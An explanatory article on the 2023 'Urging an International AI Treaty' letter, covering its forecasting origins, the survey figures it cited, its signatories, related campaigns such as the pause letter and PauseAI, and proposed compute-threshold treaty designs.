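# The 2023 AI Treaty letter and the campaigns for a pause and for international control of AI

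## What was the AI Treaty letter, and how did it come about?

The AI Treaty letter was an open letter calling on governments to negotiate an international treaty on AI safety. It came out at the end of October 2023 under the title *Urging an International AI Treaty*. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster who was studying for a master's degree in mathematics in Norway, led the five people behind it. They timed it for the Bletchley summit, the first intergovernmental meeting on AI safety, which the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November.

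By the time the AI Treaty letter appeared, open letters about AI had become common. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It had more than 30,000 signatures by September, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In May a group of activists in Utrecht founded PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a global pause on training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI called protests in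 several countries for 21 October. The AI Treaty letter was published on 30 October, and that same week 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley.

Much of the treaty debate turns on a quantity called training compute. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) over and over until its outputs improve, and nearly all of that work is addition and multiplication. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single sum or product of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total for the whole training run. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

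training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads during training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator can calculate this number before training starts, which makes it attractive for a treaty. But it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, and as training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

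The organisers asked for the "ratification" of a treaty, not only its signature. A state that signs a treaty endorses the text and takes on a duty not to undermine it before deciding whether to ratify. Only ratification binds the state to the terms, and it usually needs domestic approval. In the US, two thirds of the senators present must agree. A state can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The US signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force.

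### The forecasting project behind the letter

The idea for the letter grew out of work by Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters who estimate the probability of world events and publish some of the results. In September 2022, one member wrote on the group's site that almost all of the forecasters seemed to think there was at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and that many said 10% or more.

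In 2023 they turned to policy. A project page on Manifund, a site where donors fund small charitable projects, describes forecasts for two policies. "Policy PAUSE" was the six-month moratorium from the pause letter. The other was the signing or implementation of a draft AI treaty to ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), and cooperate internationally on safety. The later letter's list of treaty components does not include dismantling hardware.

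These were conditional forecasts. The forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is if the policy happens and how likely it is otherwise, and takes the difference as a rough measure of the policy's effect. But the difference can also include the effect of whatever led to the policy, a problem that matters more for a treaty than for most policies. Washington and Beijing would probably agree to dismantle GPU clusters only after something had frightened them.

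It is hard to know how the forecasters dealt with this, because no figures from either forecast seem to have been published. Bilge offered the forecasts and the draft treaty to anyone who emailed him, and Samotsvety's list of posts has no entries between February 2023 and October 2024.

Bilge went to Manifund for money to improve the forecasts and the treaty, and to run an open letter. The budget came to $9,000:

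- $2,000 for a professional web developer
- $1,000 for a year of web hosting
- $2,000 to pay forecasters for work they had already done
- $2,000 to pay forecasters for the next project
- $2,000 for the work of Bilge and others on the treaty

Everyone had worked unpaid until then. Bilge expected Siméon Campos, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez to help spread the results and get them put into practice. Of the three, only Campos appears among the organisers of the finished letter. Wasil contributed to a separate proposal, and on 1 November 2023 he uploaded Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023).

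The applicants acknowledged that an early push for a treaty might produce a weak one that made a strong one harder to get later. They also saw a risk that, if they succeeded completely, people with bad motives might capture the new institutions. Finally, they recognized that the effort might get no traction.

Austin Chen, a reviewer on Manifund, approved the project but expected an open letter to have "~nil" impact unless Bilge worked with other people in AI governance. Bilge agreed and replied that the team would not go ahead without significant support from that field. Marcus Abramovitch, the donor, liked the low price and knew of nobody else trying to quantify the effects of AI policies, but he worried that forecasting in this area might amount to guessing, with numbers attached to make the guesses look credible. That worry seems fair, and it is hard to settle with unpublished forecasts.

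### The text of the letter

*Urging an International AI Treaty* opens by calling on governments to respond to three kinds of potentially catastrophic risk. Misuse means people doing harm with AI, for instance by designing a bioweapon. Systemic risks arise from the way AI systems spread through society, without any single bad actor. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them.

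The signatories then appeal to authority, citing first a figure about what AI researchers believe and then earlier public statements on AI risk. The best known such statement was the extinction statement. They write that a treaty's central aim should be to prevent the "unchecked escalation" of AI capabilities while keeping the benefits. They suggest four components: global compute thresholds, a "CERN for AI Safety", "safe APIs" (an API is the interface through which outside software uses a model) and a compliance commission.

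The word "threshold" caused some confusion. When the text appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, a reader asked whether it meant a maximum that nobody may exceed. The reply was "That is my interpretation, yes." The organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), supports this reading, since it describes limits on the computation that can go into any given model. But in the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer and the most prominent signatory, wanted governments to agree that companies building frontier systems "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". The most natural reading of this is that developers who exceed the threshold would have to demonstrate safety. These are quite different policies, and it is plausible that people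 signed with different ones in mind.

The press release also leaves out safe APIs. The organisers introduced its list with "including", so perhaps they only wanted to be brief.

The letter then compares AI with nuclear weapons, on which rival states did manage to cooperate. Geoffrey Odlum, a signatory and former US diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, made the argument at more length in the PR Newswire release. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as evidence that states can set enforceable and verifiable rules, and thought that only political will was missing. His account is too generous to two of these treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or verification system, and India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons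 Convention, which has an inspectorate, fits his description much better.

The signatories end the letter by asking for a working group, with broad international support, to draft a blueprint for the treaty. In the press release, the organisers asked governments to set up the group at the Bletchley summit, which was two days away.

### Did half of AI researchers see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe?

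The letter states that half of AI researchers estimate more than a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. The organisers linked this claim to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had written to about 4,271 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%.

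AI Impacts had asked about catastrophe in three ways. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other two questions asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", one as a result of "future AI advances" and the other as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

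*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives the number of people who answered each question. The count of 81 in the last row comes from *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, in which Sundin, a critic, fact-checked the same claim in May 2023, five months before the letter.

| Question (2022) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
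|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149 | 5% | no published share |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) |

The letter's claim is wrong if taken literally. Half of the people who answered the third question gave 10% *or more*, but people round their guesses, and those who answered exactly 10% did not give more than 10%. Only 62 of the 162 gave 20% or more.

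The median also varied by question. It was highest for the third question, even though extinction through loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. AI Impacts suggested that this was due either to random differences between the groups of respondents or to a known bias that makes more vivid and specific stories feel more probable. The median on the broader question was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

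Sundin also objected that the question had a response rate of 4%, which he calculated by dividing 162 by 4,271. This objection is weaker than it looks, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by showing most questions only to a random subset of respondents. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in the similar 2023 survey an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A random subset of 162 is small but usable, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a share of 50% (1.96 × √(0.25/162)).

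The 83% who never took the survey could also have biased the result. Grace's best evidence on this is also from 2023. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to seek out such a survey, gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This doesn't rule out bias, but it makes it hard to believe that worried researchers produced the result by responding in large numbers.

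AI Impacts was repeating the survey in the same month as the letter, with 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures would have been a fair summary for the letter, but they came too late to be included.

Forecasters organised the letter, but they quoted an estimate from AI experts, who were more worried than "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The press release describes Bilge as a superforecaster. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 3% among AI experts. The study's question was narrower than the one behind the estimate the organisers quoted, since it had a deadline and left out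 disempowerment, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap between that estimate and the superforecasters' figure.

### Organisers, launch and reception

The PR Newswire release, dated 30 October 2023, names the five organisers. Besides Bilge, who was also lead author of the draft treaty TAISC, they were:

- Eli Lifland, co-founder of Samotsvety
- Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect who had also forecast with Samotsvety
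- Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute
- Siméon Campos, co-founder of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management and on standards for the EU

None of the organisers held a government post or worked for a large AI company, so the letter's credibility depended on its signatories. They recruited well for a project with a four-figure budget. Besides Bengio, the signatories included Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese researcher on AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council. Two others came from companies that a compute cap would restrain: Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of Anthropic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also signed, remarking that "no letter is perfect" but praising this one for calling for concrete action. The organisers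 listed twelve "highly notable" signatories in the release but gave no total, so the number of signatories can't be compared with the pause letter's 30,000.

On 1 November the forum user Loppukilpailija (2023) posted the core of the text on LessWrong. Press coverage appears to have been thin, mostly reprints of the release. The timing made sense politically but was bad for publicity. A week before the summit Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed another letter, and The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) opened by describing such letters as "amassing". On the day of the press release President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers. A day later the Center for Human-Compatible AI published *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a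 joint call from a meeting that Bengio had helped to convene.

Even the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose co-founders Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Krakovna had all signed the letter, gave it only one sentence in its monthly newsletter. *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* mentioned that an open letter for an international treaty "has been circulating", but named none of the organisers.

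## How did the treaty letter relate to the pause letter, the extinction statement and PauseAI?

The organisers of the AI Treaty letter linked to both the pause letter and the extinction statement as evidence that experts were worried, and nearly all of the treaty letter's best-known signatories had already signed one or both. PauseAI relied on the same two documents. But the four campaigns asked for quite different things, which explains much of the difference in who supported them.

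### What the pause letter and the extinction statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

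The pause letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and to have outsiders audit the results. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This was a lot to ask in six months, since nobody had a method for showing that a large language model met anything like that standard.

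The pause letter also called for measures with no time limit, including new regulators, tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It did not mention a treaty.

The pause letter drew its line at GPT-4 but did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train the model. The letter already contained the idea of a compute limit, though. It quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and answered, "That point is now."

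The extinction statement asked for much less. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The statement calls for making extinction risk a global priority, but doesn't specify a policy or who should carry it out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could therefore sign it alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called two months earlier for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

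Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went a little further than the extinction statement in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that reducing the risk would "require global action" and compared the effort needed with international cooperation to prevent nuclear war, but the signatories had not endorsed these remarks.

### PauseAI and its protests in 2023

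PauseAI took its name from the pause letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a software firm on hold to start the group. It wants a pause that lasts at least until people know how to build the most powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI lists twelve official protests in 2023, the earliest outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May. *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, in the local paper Westminster Extra, describes two campaigners who set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. On 23 May the group protested at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Five people were there, according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023).

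For the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) explained why the pause letter had led it to call for international action. It argued that companies would not risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. But countries also had reasons not to go first, so governments had to act together, and PauseAI wanted them to hold a summit to arrange this. PauseAI had therefore made most of the argument for a treaty five months before the AI Treaty letter.

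In June the protesters urged Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, to halt AI development before the summit planned for the autumn. They argued that a global pause becomes far more likely once one country has paused, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from Brussels. However, PauseAI also quoted them as saying that a pause by the UK and the US alone would be a huge step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all based in those two countries, so such a pause would have covered most of the leading developers.

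On 18 July, while the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, PauseAI demonstrated outside the Foreign Office in London for a global pause on the largest training runs.

The biggest event of the year was the international protest on 21 October. PauseAI announced it for eight countries: the US, the UK, the Netherlands, Israel, Australia, Canada, Germany and Denmark. A forum post the day before the protest, *TOMORROW*, listed only seven locations in six countries. *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) reported a call in London for a "global moratorium". In its press release, PauseAI went beyond a pause. It now wanted a ban on creating superintelligent AI, with regulation and hardware restrictions that apply before training starts, because it is very hard to stop a new capability from spreading once it exists.

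On 1 November the group took the same demands to Bletchley Park. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) described rain, road blocks and high metal fences, and reported being unable to get close enough to see the grass.

The few available turnout figures are small. Five people turned out in Brussels, and one participant estimated the crowd at a single site on 21 October at about 30 to 40. PauseAI and other groups held a march in London in early 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In 2023 PauseAI could get press coverage and put its demands to officials, but it could not show politicians that many voters cared.

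### How the demands compare

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | PauseAI | AI Treaty letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular | Mainly governments; also companies and summit guests | Governments |
| Action demanded | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Pause training of the most powerful systems; from October, also ban superintelligence | Ratify a treaty with compute thresholds, a joint safety laboratory, safe APIs and a compliance commission |
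| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until such systems are safe and under democratic control | No end date; thresholds fall over time |
| Means of enforcement | A "verifiable" pause, method not given; a government moratorium as fallback | None | Regulation and hardware restrictions before training; an international agency | Compliance commission |
| Signatories | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 | Over 350 at launch | Not a letter | Twelve named, no total given |

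The figures in the last row come from Fortune (2023) and the Future of Life Institute for the pause letter; from *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) for the extinction statement; and from PR Newswire for the AI Treaty letter. They measure different things, since anyone could add a name to the pause letter, while the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names after the text leaked early. The institute then checked the names at the top of the list.

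The pause letter and the AI Treaty letter differ most in how long their limits last. Under the pause letter, laboratories could have resumed training after six months, following whatever protocols they had agreed. The treaty letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes thresholds with "a procedure to lower these over time to account for algorithmic improvements", which only makes sense for an arrangement that lasts for years.

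The AI Treaty letter's aims were closest to PauseAI's. The treaty's organisers and PauseAI both wanted governments to restrain training through international agreement, with no fixed end date. Meindertsma later called the Bletchley declaration a small first step and argued for "binding international treaties". Westminster Extra reported that PauseAI campaigned for an "AI Pause Treaty" around the Paris summit of February 2025. The two groups differed in emphasis. PauseAI wanted training to stop first, while the treaty's organisers wanted a permanent ceiling and were less clear about where it should be.

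### Who signed what

All twelve of the AI Treaty letter's "highly notable" signatories also appear on the list of at least one of the earlier documents, and eight appear on both:

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | AI Treaty letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Krakovna, Kumar, Leahy, Selman, Tallinn, Tegmark, Yi Zeng | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus, Odlum | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Muehlhauser, Watson | Not among the prominent names | Yes | Yes |
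| Hinton, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Not among the prominent names | Yes | Not among the twelve |

Ramana Kumar is a former DeepMind researcher, Connor Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture, Bart Selman is a former president of the main US association for AI research, and Eleanor "Nell" Watson works on AI ethics and standards. The table's pause letter data come from a May 2023 Future of Life Institute list that gives only a sample of the most prominent signatories, so Muehlhauser and Watson could have signed without appearing on it.

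This overlap is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. The organisers picked the twelve because they were well known, and few well-known people were willing to sign warnings about catastrophic risk from AI in 2023. Those who were willing would probably have signed any competent letter on the subject.

The AI Treaty letter cites Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as people who have warned about AI, but nothing suggests that they signed it. A list of twelve names can't prove that they didn't, though organisers who introduced Bengio as the "Godfather of AI" would hardly have left out Hinton, let alone OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, if they had signed.

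The heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all signed the extinction statement, which did not commit them to anything. None of them is on the signatory lists of the pause letter or the AI Treaty letter, which would have restrained their companies. Krakovna, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, did sign the AI Treaty letter. In its October demands, PauseAI said that companies that sign statements that the technology could kill everyone should show that they would prefer not to build it.

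Gary Marcus signed the pause letter and the AI Treaty letter but not the extinction statement. He wanted a treaty even though extinction did not worry him much for the time being, "because the scenarios are not that concrete", as he explained in the Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. He was concerned that companies were building systems they could not control well, with risks that might fall short of extinction.

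### Ties between the organisations

The pause letter fed directly into the treaty project, since its moratorium was one of the two policies that Bilge's forecasting group had studied.

The Future of Life Institute helped publicise the treaty letter in its newsletter but does not seem to have run the campaign. It listed the letter among several outside campaigns before the Bletchley summit, alongside one by ControlAI, a group that lobbies against the development of superintelligence. In its own letter that month, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, the institute asked US lawmakers for a federal licensing regime.

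There is less evidence of a link between the treaty's organisers and PauseAI. AITreaty.org and PauseAI Global appear in the same coalition, which shows that they were willing to be publicly associated, but not that they planned anything together in 2023. Both targeted the Bletchley summit, but so did nearly everyone else speaking publicly about AI risk. None of the five organisers or twelve notable signatories is listed in the press release as a member of PauseAI.

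Bilge and Leahy both went on to work at ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, had signed the extinction statement as head of strategy at Leahy's company, Conjecture. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list from 2025, includes Leahy, Miotti, Muehlhauser, Campos and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. These links are good evidence that the campaigners came to form one small community, but they are little evidence of how closely the campaigners worked together in October 2023. The later jobs at ControlAI also do not make the AI Treaty letter a ControlAI project.

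### Criticisms of the campaigns

Many critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. This was embarrassing for the pause letter, because the first work in its references is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

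Hendrycks replied to this kind of objection in the extinction statement's press release. He argued that governments and industry have to grapple with both immediate risks, such as misinformation and malicious use, and the threat that future systems pose. The pause letter's text contains a better reply, since its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, and asked for watermarks and liability. The AI Treaty letter is more open to the objection. Misuse and systemic risks are among its concerns, but a cap on training compute would not help a worker whom an existing system treats unfairly. Neither side offered much evidence in 2023 on whether the campaigns actually took attention from such people.

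Other critics disagreed with the campaigns about the size of the risk, and better campaigning could not have settled that disagreement. In July 2023 more than 1,370 people, including company founders and academics, signed a letter arguing that AI would not end with "evil robot overlords" destroying humanity (Taylor, 2023).

Critics also suspected that the warnings served the large AI companies. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, said in *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023) that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming. The comment was about the summit, but it fits the extinction statement well. A company that calls its product as dangerous as nuclear war also advertises the product's power, and a company with a large legal department can comply with strict rules more easily. The Decoder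 pointed out that the signatories did not include Meta, which was then releasing its models openly, or its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

A compute threshold most restricts the companies with the most compute. It is hard to see the AI Treaty letter as favoring OpenAI when its central demand was to limit the training runs on which OpenAI's lead depended. The pause letter is more complicated, because a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while competitors caught up, and Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, launched a competitor, xAI, that same year. This is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but not those of the thousands of signatories who had no AI company. The worry that regulation would favor large companies seems most serious for licensing, which the Future of Life Institute wanted and which could keep small developers out.

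Finally, a six-month pause looked futile. Companies were unlikely to stop, and if they had, they could have spent the time preparing larger training runs to start when the pause ended. Max Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected the pause letter to stop companies. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but competition trapped them: "So no company can pause alone." On this view, the letter was worthwhile because it put pressure on governments, which can bind all the companies at once.

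That is a decent defence of the pause letter, and also an argument for going straight to a treaty. But treaties are slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and entered into force four years after it opened for signature. The British and American pause that PauseAI proposed until the summit would have covered a few months of such a gap, whereas the AI Treaty letter's four components include no interim measures. The British government was not interested in either approach. According to PauseAI's October press release, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard controls" to come out of Bletchley.

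## How would an AI treaty, an IAEA for AI or a CERN for AI have worked?

The AI Treaty letter describes each of its four components in one sentence and gives no numbers. The details have to come from draft treaties, above all Bilge's own TAISC, and from later research on how states could enforce such rules.

### Compute thresholds

States would agree on a maximum number of FLOP for training a model and pass laws against exceeding it. Inspectors would have to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they are used for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposed ways to find this out. Chip makers would report sales, cloud companies would report how much compute each customer uses, and authorities would use satellites, electricity records and customs data to look for undeclared data centres.

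An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. To reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 of them would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

Sixteen H100s would need about five years. A threshold is enforceable because small clusters, though easy to hide, are slow. The largest known data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, could finish in half an hour if all its chips could work on one run at the same efficiency.

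Now suppose algorithms double in efficiency three times. A developer can then get the same capability from 10²⁴ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold has to fall to that number. The 1,000 chips would need less than four days, and the sixteen chips about seven months.

Estimates of how soon this would happen differ a lot:

| Source of estimate | Compute needed for the same capability halves every | Time for three halvings |
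|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 11 months | 2 years 10 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) | 8.4 months | 2 years 1 month |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2 months | 6 months |

The middle estimate is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. The fastest estimate tracks which model has matched a given level of capability with the least compute so far, and its author weighted the levels subjectively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also found that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, but advised against trusting the exact numbers. The middle estimate seems the most reasonable to plan with, though it predates recent reasoning models.

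In the slowest estimate, 88% of the measured progress came from changes that bring larger gains at larger scale. If that is right, a treaty that capped compute would also slow the progress that weakens the cap.

### The laboratory, the interface and the commission

States would pay for the "CERN for AI Safety", a shared laboratory, and send researchers to it. *Urging an International AI Treaty* describes it as a platform for "safe AI development" as well as safety research, so it could build its own models. Members would have to check the laboratory's security and what it trains. The laboratory could also fail for lack of money. *CERN for AI*, a later European design from the International Center for Future Generations, proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, while the real CERN runs on little more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

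Safe APIs were meant to make restraint easier to accept. A country that gave up large training runs could still use capable models over the internet, while the operator kept the models and could limit what they did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

Somebody would have to check that the models stayed within safe limits, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. A government might also hesitate to depend on an interface that a foreign rival could switch off. Still, the reviewers considered trade and sharing the benefits of AI the two most promising incentives for joining a treaty.

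The compliance commission would receive declarations of chips and data centres and send inspectors to verify them. The letter makes it responsible for monitoring but does not specify what happens after a violation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have states report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto. Inspectors could warn other governments about a violation by either country, but that country could veto any punishment by the Council. A state could also leave the treaty with six months' notice.

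### What TAISC added

TAISC was much stricter than the letter. Scholefield and colleagues, who thank Bilge in their acknowledgements, describe two limits:

- Above 10²³ FLOP, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models.
- Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody could.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. TAISC would therefore have barred a company from training even GPT-3 on its own. It would have moved frontier development into one laboratory and capped it near the level it had already reached, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the upper limit.

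An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would have overseen all this. The draft that Bilge described on Manifund also provided for dismantling large GPU clusters. Inspectors would otherwise have had very little time to act, since 1,000 H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in three days. But companies also need large clusters to run existing models for their customers, so dismantling them would have been far more expensive than a ban on new training. Dismantling may not have been essential to the plan, since a forecasting question, *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, requires only the laboratory, the commission and the ban on large runs outside the laboratory.

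### Inspecting others or doing the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities that states and companies run. CERN does physics research itself, using equipment its members jointly fund. An IAEA for AI would leave development to companies and inspect them, while a CERN for AI would employ the developers.

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote in a post called "Governance of superintelligence" that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA to inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and to restrict deployment. They wanted to leave less capable systems alone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the idea of such an agency in June but pointed out that only member states could create it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also lists the Pope among the early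 supporters.

Gary Marcus proposed both kinds of institution that spring. He and the researcher Anka Reuel called for a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI, and he told the US Senate that the world might also need something like CERN for AI safety. He later signed the AI Treaty letter, which included a proposal very close to the second idea.

PauseAI wanted a treaty that would set up an international AI safety agency. By 2024 it had settled on a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, alongside limits based on a model's size and on whether its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4. PauseAI warns in its proposal that a badly implemented pause can backfire.

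The clearest proposal for a CERN for AI was the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in October 2023. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues describe, only MAGIC would be allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The compute-cap treaty combined the IAEA and CERN models. Developers would have to follow safety rules for systems at or above 10²¹ FLOP, and states would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty and research how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, which would be quick but would bind very few countries.

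### How later drafts changed the design

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, wanted a treaty that governments could sign before they agreed on a pause. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", which Bengio, Hinton and others had recommended in 2024. Companies could keep training AI models, but if an audit revealed unacceptable risk, governments would have to stop them.

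In the 2025 version by Scholefield and colleagues, national AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and test models during training, with access to their inner workings. The treaty would not exempt a joint laboratory. It would be easier to sign than TAISC, but it would depend on countries trusting each other's audits. The institutes would mostly have to test models from their own countries, because companies and governments would not give foreigners that much access. The Chinese government, for example, would have to trust the US institute's findings about OpenAI's models.

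The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the US and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) might stay in force for decades. Under Article IV of a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. An international agency oversees runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP and can grant exceptions, for instance for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote of its council.

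MIRI also wants every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would be exempt and could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is easily enough to exceed the lower threshold in secret but far below the upper one.

The bigger change is in how MIRI deals with algorithmic progress. The treaty letter relied on lowering the thresholds over time, whereas Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make them less effective, including work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites and better AI chips. This would keep the threshold effective for longer, but it would require policing research as well as hardware.

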